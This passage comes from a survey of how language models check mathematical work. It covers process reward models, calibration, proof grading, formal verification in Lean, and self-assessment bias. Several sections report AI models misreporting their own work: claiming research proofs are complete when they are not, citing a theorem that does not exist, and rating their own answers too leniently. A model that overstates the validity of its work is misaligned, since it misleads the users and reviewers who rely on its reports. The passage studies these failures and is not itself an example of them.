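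Sampling more continuations doesn't remove this noise. If the model repairs a false step 10% of the time and completes the solution from a sound step 10% of the time, both steps have the same success rate, and measuring it more precisely won't distinguish them. Checking the final answer also misses errors in solutions that still end correctly. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

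### Correcting the automatic labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Between 61% and 67% of the hard labels matched the human labels, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The paper proposes a two-stage correction.

Before a step's label is computed, a language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and decides whether a later step explicitly revised the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In the example, both successful continuations corrected step 3, so the hard label for step 3 changes from 1 to 0.

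This doesn't help with sound steps from which the model failed to complete the solution, so the second stage addresses those. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain the PRM and repeat. This assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label, so a PRM that is confidently wrong could replace good labels with wrong ones.

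On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the method's first stage and 57.4 after both stages. Most of the gain came from catching more errors. On MATH, the share of errors it located rose from 21.5% to 55.2%, while the share of correct solutions it passed rose only from 77.8% to 79.8%. A similar model trained on human labels scored about the same overall, at 56.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored much higher, at 73.5, but it had about 12 times as much training data and stricter filtering of its labels.

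### Learning from final answers alone

The method of Jia and colleagues needs neither human step labels nor continuations. It treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. The PRM estimates a probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by step t, and the method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

p = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ / α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / α)

The constant α controls how strongly the largest probabilities dominate p. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and α = 1, p is 0.61, between the average of 0.48 and the maximum of 0.9. Training adjusts the individual estimates by comparing p with whether the final answer was wrong.

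Using the maximum would match the weakest-link idea more directly, but it failed. By the last step the model has processed the entire solution, so it can predict the outcome there without relying on the earlier positions. The weighted sum gives each position some influence.

On ProcessBench, this method scored 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels on the same model and training solutions. In a separate test with a smaller model, the researchers labeled each solution using human step labels instead of its final answer. The method then came close to a PRM trained on every step label, so much of its remaining disadvantage may come from solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

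*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a score of 44.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, also using only final answers. The method trains the score at every token to predict the score at the end. On a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score from a general version of the model dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

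Gan and colleagues allow for recovery explicitly. Their PRM estimates for each step a probability of breaking a valid derivation, bₜ, and a probability of repairing a broken one, cₜ. The probability gₜ that the derivation is currently valid is then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)cₜ

If g is 0.95 before the false step 3, and that step has b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, g falls to 0.10. If the next step redoes the sum to correct the mistake, with b = 0.05 and c = 0.8, g rises to 0.82. This method suits reasoning models that correct themselves, and it lets the researchers train on human step labels and final answers together. When the PRM guided a search for solutions, results were on average 5.6% better than with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. That comparison did not test how well the PRM locates the first error.

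### Scores or written critiques?

A model that writes a critique before giving its verdict can work through calculations that it has no room for when it outputs only a score. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). In its critique, QwQ-32B-Preview tested the rule on 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified that step as the error.

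GPRM writes a critique of each step that covers four points: whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps solve the problem. Its input also includes its verdicts on the earlier steps. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the verifier named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases when it was not shown the later steps and in 15.7% when it was.

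Later steps help locate an error because it can look harmless where it begins. A verifier that reads only forward may accept an unjustified assumption and flag an error several steps later, when the assumption leads to a contradiction. Wang and colleagues therefore check both whether the preceding text supports a step and whether the step supports the next one. If the checks disagree, their method examines that part in more detail and compares possible origins of the error. Looking ahead requires more computation during a search, since every partial solution has to be completed before the verifier can judge its latest step.

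Models that write critiques are not clearly better on ProcessBench than models that only give scores. Zhang and colleagues report that GPRM, their critique-writing model, gains 5.4 points over a strong baseline, but their ProcessBench table omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which writes no critiques. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores 73.5, close to the 74.3 of GPRM 4B, and its largest version scores higher than GPRM 14B. FxAI-DM, which writes no text either, also scores slightly higher than GPRM 14B.

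On Hard2Verify, long reasoning seems to matter more than the critique format. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B scored 45.3, the best process reward model (PRM) scored 37.3, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 21.3. The reasoning models are also newer, so some of their lead may come from knowing more mathematics.

### Is a step score a probability?

A score between 0 and 1 could be the probability that the steps so far are valid, or the probability that continuing from them will lead to the right answer. These can differ widely. After a sound first step in an olympiad problem, the first probability is 1, but the second may be close to 0 for a weak model. The second may also be above one half after an error, when the first is 0, if the model usually corrects that error later.

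*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the probability of success:

qₜ = P(final answer correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

The chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on which model continues it, but the validity of its steps doesn't. A process reward model (PRM) that is calibrated for one model's chance of success may therefore be badly calibrated for another's. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading PRMs often overestimate this chance.

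Overestimates matter when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

independent attempts, rounded up. If q is 0.1, N is 29. If the PRM says 0.3 instead, the system makes only nine attempts, and its real chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A PRM that ranks every partial solution correctly can still cause this failure.

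Researchers can't observe q, the probability that a continuation from a given step succeeds, so they estimate it by sampling continuations. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) computes a process reward model's (PRM's) Brier score against the share of continuations that succeed, along with a "Positive Brier" score that counts only overestimates. With K continuations, sampling noise adds q(1 − q)/K to the ordinary Brier score on average. A PRM that predicts q exactly would therefore still score about 0.03 on average when q = 0.5 and K = 8.

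Agnihotri and Kapoor measured validity instead, on 16,548 labeled steps from ProcessBench. They recalibrated each verifier with Platt scaling on 100 labeled solutions. The "untrained readout" scores are the ordinary token probabilities of a Qwen model the same size as FxAI-DM.

| Verifier | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained readout | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
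| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | – | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| FxAI-DM | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

A hundred labeled solutions were enough to make these scores well calibrated on similar problems. The Brier scores are low even after accounting for the fact that most steps are correct. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions, and if each contains one wrong step, 13% of all steps are wrong. Forecasting that rate for every step would give a Brier score of 0.116, nearly three times FxAI-DM's.

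An AUROC of 0.972 is compatible with an F1 of 77% because naming the first error requires a series of correct verdicts. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, independently, it passes a flawless eight-step solution only 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The AUROC also pools steps from all the solutions, so it may partly reflect which problems are hard.

Calibration may not carry over to harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor also recalibrated FxAI-DM on problems of mixed difficulty and used it to estimate the probability that a small model's whole answers were correct. On problems the small model mostly failed, the estimates averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

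Another of their experiments tested how a step's validity relates to reaching the right answer. For 800 failed answers, they had the small model try again from just before the step that FxAI-DM flagged, and from just after it. The model succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% when it restarted after it. When the step was chosen at random, the restart point made no difference. This suggests that the flagged steps were often real errors, though the model sometimes reached the right answer after one. Labels based on whether continuations reach the right answer would therefore count some of these steps as correct.

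Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to give the score both meanings at once. Their PRM estimates hₜ, the probability that step t is the first to go wrong if all earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

If the error probabilities for the four steps of the algebra solution are 0.02, 0.02, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability that every step is correct is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.26. The probability that step 3 is the first error is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.7, or 0.67. The product over all steps has the same meaning for every problem, so it can be used to compare solutions to different problems. But it equals the probability of a right answer only if every wrong step leads to a wrong answer and every wrong answer comes from a wrong step. The first condition fails when a later step repairs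 an error or a wrong step happens to give the right answer.

All of these scores come from a separate reading of the solution. Theron asked four open models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, to state their confidence after each step while solving the problem. At their first error, their average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561 when comparing only steps at the same position, so that the higher error rate of later steps couldn't raise the score. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at under 2% of the other models'.

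## Can a model tell a valid proof from a plausible one?

A proof has no final answer to compare with a known one, and a single bad step can void an argument that is otherwise correct. Here is a short proof that √8 is irrational, meaning that it isn't a ratio of two whole numbers:

1. Suppose √8 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then a² = 8b², so a² is divisible by 8.
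3. So a is divisible by 8, and a = 8c for some whole number c.
4. Substituting gives b² = 8c², so b is divisible by 8 too, which contradicts step 1.

The conclusion is true, but the proof is invalid. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, since 4² = 16 is divisible by 8 but 4 isn't. Replacing every 8 with a 2 gives the standard proof that √2 is irrational, in which step 3 is correct.

The two proofs look alike, and neither gives a reason for step 3. A judge will accept both if it treats the step as routine and reject both if it requires a stated reason. To judge both correctly, it has to work out whether the step can be justified in each proof. It also has to decide how much repair to allow, because a small change fixes the √8 proof. In that proof, a must be divisible by 4, which is enough for a contradiction.

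### Advanced proofs marked by experts

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues had 11 models judge whether 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems were valid, and explain their verdicts. Another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table shows the results for seven of the models and the share of 200 undergraduate problems that each could prove.

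| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
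| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

When GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) correctly rejected a proof, it gave a wrong or incomplete reason about a quarter of the time, so a user who followed its explanation would often have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

Treated as confidence scores, these verdicts have an AUROC of 0.76 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.8 (the average of the acceptance and rejection rates). How far to trust an acceptance also depends on how many valid proofs there are to begin with. If r is the share of valid proofs, t the share of those that the judge accepts and s the share of invalid proofs that it rejects, then

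P(valid | accepted) = rt / (rt + (1 − r)(1 − s))

When half the proofs are valid, a proof that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts has a 75% chance of being valid, and one that Claude accepts has a 61% chance. On harder problems, where only a fifth of the proofs are valid, the chances fall to 42% and 28%.

A model can be too strict about details and still miss large gaps. Kong and colleagues also classified the wrong verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a harmless choice of notation or an omission that mathematicians consider normal. It accepted 112 invalid proofs. Two thirds of these had reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and unjustified leaps, and another 22% were incomplete or referred to the wrong earlier steps.

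These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which a smaller model's verdict changed from one reading to the next.

### Are good provers good judges?

Claude Opus 4.8 proved the second-largest share of the undergraduate problems, but of all 11 models it rejected the fewest invalid proofs. To compare the two skills on the same mathematics, Kong and colleagues looked at 31 doctoral-level problems for which they had both the models' own attempts and proofs to judge. GPT-5.5-xhigh proved the most, 62%. The best judge was GLM-5.2, which proved only 36%. (The score for judging was the harmonic mean of the two rates, counting only rejections for the right reason.)

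Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between proving and judging scores was 0.21, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), and these tendencies partly cancel out in the overall judging score.

A model can also miss a kind of error that it rarely makes. Only 2% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's failed proofs were structurally incomplete, but it often accepted other proofs with that fault.

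None of the tests of proof judging described here includes the strongest models of late 2026, and models have proved major open problems since then. If the correlation of 0.78 holds, newer models should reject more invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude Opus 4.8 shows that being better at proving theorems doesn't guarantee this.

### Olympiad proofs

Models are better at judging proofs of competition problems. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in April 2026 on human-graded olympiad proofs. The average of the two rates ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 71.5% on Kong and colleagues' proofs, probably because those proofs involve more advanced mathematics and were selected to be hard to judge.

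The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's average by 27.3 percentage points because the model rejected many valid proofs. With that prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. A user who reads "invalid" without knowing how strict the prompt was therefore can't tell how serious the objection is.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways a small model can accept a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and agree with it, or it may supply the missing argument itself and not count the gap as an error. With the √8 proof, it could notice that a is at least divisible by 4, finish the argument that way and report that the proof is valid. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

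Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, studied partial credit in October 2026. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors that should cost a chosen number of marks. Two people graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The measure of agreement is the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

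Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i marks and the other j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen if their marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of four marks counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

The two human graders agreed with a kappa of 0.76. The researchers compared 14 of the study's 20 models with the human marks. All 14 scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without these the best reached 0.53. The 0.53 figure is more relevant to self-assessment, since a model with a new proof has no reference solution.

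Models often gave too many marks. With the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.4 to 2.2 too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. The comparison used only 48 solutions, so chance could explain part of the gap between the human graders and the best models. As with PRMBench, the planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

A high score on such tests may also reflect style. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) applied a rule that ignores the mathematics to a public set of graded proofs. The rule predicts "incorrect" if the text contains the word "triangle", "correct" if it contains a row of three dashes, and "incorrect" otherwise. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry and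 OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes.

### What models claim about their research proofs

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared online. GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt at each.

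Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight attempts at three of these questions by a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim that the model hadn't justified. One question is whether shifting a certain probability distribution from quantum field theory changes which events have probability zero. In one attempt, Gemini assumed that this distribution is equivalent to a simpler one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the proof followed correctly from that assumption, but the assumption is false in three dimensions, the case in the question.

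Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then searched the proofs for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", and had a model decide whether each flagged claim needed a proof. This identified four of the eight proofs as faulty. In the other four, Gemini had misapplied a real theorem or formula without using such a phrase, so the method missed the error. Every proof in the sample was faulty, so the test didn't measure how often the method would flag a valid one.

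The second batch, in June 2026, was formally refereed. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models many times. At least two experts read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. The editors judged 17 solutions flawless or in need of only minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

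According to the editors' summaries, five of the 22 failed solutions contained an open admission that they were incomplete. The summaries mention no such admission in the 17 that passed, so an admission was strong evidence of failure. Half of the 34 solutions without a recorded admission passed, compared with 44% of all solutions, so the absence of one was only weak evidence of correctness. Used as a confidence score, the admissions have an AUROC of about 0.61, similar to that of coding agents' reports that a step is complete. The count is rough because the referees were assessing the mathematics and the writing, and may not have mentioned every admission.

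The systems' setup also affected these claims. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had instructions not to return until it had a complete proof, and the summaries record no admission in any of its five failures. Three of the five admissions came from Momus, a Princeton program built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A software fault inserted disclaimers into some of its output, so the model may not have written all of those admissions.

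Two of ChatGPT's failures show how a wrong proof can look finished. On a problem about a random process, it claimed that its proof was complete and unconditional, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere. ChatGPT called this the key point in its solution, and a reviewer found the resulting error in the argument for uniqueness. On a geometry problem, it deduced the result from an almost identical theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper, but the paper contains no such theorem.

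Referees repeatedly found that the systems covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so length and careful formatting are poor signs that a proof is valid. A partial result can still be useful if it is presented as one. On the same geometry problem, one of the university programs made progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the theorem.

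Models also claim to have proved statements that are false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they often did so with false statements based on recent research papers, even though GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO in May 2026.

### Checking a research proof step by step

A judge that reads a whole proof at once may accept a false claim because everything around it looks sound. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tries to prevent this by having a model rewrite each step in more detail. For each step, the model lists which facts come from earlier in the proof, which come from the literature and which it treats as elementary. It must prove each result from the literature or give a precise source, and confirm that the result applies.

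Each step starts as "open". The model marks it "verified" if it finds the detailed version correct and "flawed" if it can point to a definite error, such as a false statement. It then checks whether each supposed flaw is only an objection to wording. The method accepts a proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it after five rounds without progress.

In June 2026, Sun used GPT-5.4 models to compare this method with simpler prompts on 21 AI-written proofs from the first batch of First Proof. The figures are averages over three runs.

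| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step checks, Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

The strict checks caught all ten invalid proofs, but gave no more correct verdicts overall than reading one sentence at a time. With so few invalid proofs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Sun chose the method to avoid accepting flawed proofs, so rejecting one more valid proof may be acceptable, but the sample is too small to show that the strict checks really catch more flawed proofs and reject more valid ones.

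All three valid proofs that the method rejected depended on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One concerned a group inside a larger group of a standard type. Specialists assume that such groups can be written as matrices, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the model didn't accept the assumption. When Sun supplied a reference solution, the method accepted that proof. Checking strictly enough to find hidden gaps can therefore lead the method to reject proofs that any specialist would accept.

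Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training data included First Proof material, since the solutions and expert comments were public by then. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well it would judge a new proof.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), published in November 2025, describes a model trained both to write proofs and to find faults in them. The researchers first train a verifier, then use it to reward the model that writes the proofs. That model also has to assess its own work, and earns more if it finds and fixes problems before it submits the proof. A simple reward of this kind (an illustration, not DeepSeek's formula) is

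reward = y − ½(y − s)²

where y is the verifier's mark for the proof, 1 or 0, and s is the mark the model gives itself. A bad proof earns −0.5 if the model calls it valid and 0 if the model admits the fault. Fixing the proof earns 1, so honesty pays better than bluffing and a repair pays best.

The weakness is that the verifier defines what counts as a fault. If it accepts the √8 proof, a model that submits the proof with full confidence gets the maximum reward. DeepSeek's researchers add a check on the verifier's criticisms, called meta-verification, to stop it from reporting faults that don't exist. They also use extra computation to check hard new proofs, and train on the results instead of human marks. This lets the verifier improve along with the prover, but it doesn't help with errors that every check misses.

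Training on verdicts alone can teach a judge to look for the wrong thing. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match human verdicts on proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested the judge on a set of solutions, half of them right, to problems with numerical answers. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. But the trained judge accepted only 17% of the right solutions, down from 67%. It had become much stricter without becoming clearly better at detecting wrong mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to spot signs of a weak proof, such as missing justifications.

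One remedy is to reward the judge for its explanation as well as its verdict. Kong and colleagues trained one 35-billion-parameter judge this way and another on the verdict alone, then tested both on 94 proofs they hadn't seen. The judge rewarded for both rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones.

The mix of examples mattered more. Adding hard proofs, most of them invalid, raised the rejection rate to 79.8% but cut the acceptance of valid proofs to 56.8%. Kong and colleagues then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. With these, the judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones, a better balance than GPT-5.5-xhigh's 63.2% and 80.0% on the same 94 proofs. The proofs were new to the judge, but some of the problems may not have been, so it could do worse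 on unfamiliar mathematics.

### Repeated and unanimous checks

A model's verdict can change from one reading to the next, so a natural precaution is to check a proof several times. Kong and colleagues' final system runs eight checks and accepts a proof only if all eight approve it. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning that it rejects a valid proof. If the checks are independent, the chance that a valid proof passes all eight is

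0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so the system rejects a third of the valid proofs. In return, an invalid proof that fools a single check 30% of the time would pass all eight less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. In Kong and colleagues' test, a single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the checks had been independent, only 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight, but 79.4% did. The eight checks together rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs, up from 77.0% with one check, whereas independent checks would have rejected nearly 100%. All eight checks missed most of the invalid proofs that a single check missed.

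Ospanov and colleagues found a similar limit. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement with the human graders by only about 5% over a single mark. The researchers had set the models to vary their output very little, which made the 16 marks more alike.

Checks that look for different things should share fewer errors. Naik and colleagues used 12 checks with eight different prompts, including one for the logic of each step and one for the use of theorems, and accepted a proof if at least eight checks approved it. If the checks were independent and had the error rates in the example above, this rule would accept more than 99.9% of valid proofs and about 1% of invalid ones. In practice, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's average of the two rates from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of olympiad proofs. The model also gave the same verdict in three repeated runs on 92% of the proofs, up from 77%.

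The number of approvals could also serve as a confidence score, so that a proof approved in all 12 checks would rank above one approved in eight. This score would need recalibration, because 12 approvals from checks that miss the same errors are much weaker evidence than 12 independent approvals.

A model can also use extra computation to compare possible marks. In Ospanov and colleagues' method, the model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates the defences for fairness, concentrating on the marks that still look plausible. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.63 with this method and at most 0.46 with a majority vote using about the same number of rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already had a kappa of 0.66, didn't improve. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a proof of something new.

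### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It would reject step 3 of the √8 proof even if the surrounding text were plausible. With a Lean proof, nobody has to estimate whether the reasoning is valid or rely on the model's confidence.

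In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was written in Lean, and an explanation for human readers came afterwards. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution found. That claim was less certain than the proof, because a search for earlier solutions can miss one.

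The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended. One correct way to state that √8 is irrational is that no positive whole numbers a and b satisfy a² = 8b². If someone mistakenly adds the condition that a is smaller than b, the statement becomes trivially true, because a² is then always less than 8b². The kernel would accept a one-line proof of the new statement, but that proof would not establish that √8 is irrational.

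A person therefore still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof. Reading them takes a minute for a statement about whole numbers, but can take much longer in research, where the definitions may be new. Sun notes that Lean depends on libraries that people build and maintain by hand, which limits the advanced mathematics that current systems can formalize. In May 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models could not yet use Lean reliably on difficult research problems, and some systems cost more than $50 per problem.

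Many proofs still exist only in ordinary mathematical prose. Sun cites an OpenAI model that used informal reasoning to disprove Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. If a model fails to translate such a proof into Lean, the proof may be wrong, or the translation may be too hard.

*FaithSieve* (August 2026) combines the two approaches by using formal evidence to judge informal proofs. The system splits a proof into small units and searches for suspicious ones. In a test with 25 flawed olympiad proofs, the search covered the first error in 23. Splitting a proof can also lose the error. Two experts examined 50 split proofs and found that the first error had survived in 43. In the other seven, the formal check could approve every unit even though the original proof was wrong.

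## Is a model a better or a worse judge of its own work than an outsider?

People who check their own work may go easy on it, but they may also remember which parts were guesses. Similarly, a language model could be too lenient toward its own output and also know something about its own reliability that no other model can learn. Leniency hurts calibration because it raises the model's confidence in everything it writes. The private knowledge would help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which would improve the AUROC.

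### The same answer under two labels

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether models judge their own answers leniently, using six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The answers were identical in both positions, so the difference in confidence comes from how the conversation presents them.

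The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was for answers labeled as the model's own. For the last column, the model chose one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers converted its choices to numbers.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
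| GSM8K, six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Results vary widely around the averages. Qwen3 30B's stated percentage was 35 points higher for its own answers on MMLU, but less than one point higher on GSM8K.

The researchers propose presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. On MMLU this lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. It needs no training and works with any chat model. But only a quarter of the answers in this test were correct, so anything that lowers confidence would also lower the ECE. The fix also leaves much of the overconfidence in place. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to 198% to 315% when the answers were labeled as the model's own, and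 135% to 243% when they were labeled as the user's.

For each question, three of the four answers labeled as the model's own were ones it hadn't picked, so the MMLU test measures the effect of the label more than how a model judges answers it actually gave. The researchers suggest that a model is more confident in an answer labeled as its own because the label implies that it was confident when it gave the answer. In ordinary use, this would count the same judgment twice, since the model's confidence already influenced which answer it chose.

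None of these tests covers an essay or a program. The closest evidence on long outputs is a small experiment with coding agents by Kaddour and colleagues, in which models rated their own patches about as highly as another model's.

### Errors a model corrects only for others

A model can also fail to correct an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same faulty answer either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished turn, then let the model continue. In one example, where the faulty answer to 1 + 1 was 3, the model explained that the answer is 2 when the user had written the error, but ended its turn without correcting it when the error appeared to be its own.

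Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. If it succeeds in 50% of cases with the user's errors and 18% with its own, the blind spot is 64%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, tested on trivial questions, GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and faulty model-written solutions to harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot was 97% on the GSM8K solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41%.

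The two conditions differ in position in the conversation as well as in apparent author. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can naturally stop at the end of a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences. The blind spot therefore measures how often a model interrupts itself without being asked, which is a different task from rating an answer on request.

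Whether an error is presented as the model's own or the user's also seems to matter less for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models a user's message containing errors they had previously made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models might be unable to recognize the rest under any label, or this prompt might not have led them to look for those errors.

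Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The model therefore had the knowledge to fix most of these errors.

Training data probably explains why it didn't use that knowledge. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the examples that developers use to train chat models. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%, although the tests were mostly mathematical and more than 98% of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics.

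Tsui also found a difference inside two models with seven to eight billion parameters. The average difference d between a model's activations when it reads an error in its own turn and in the user's turn is

d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user)

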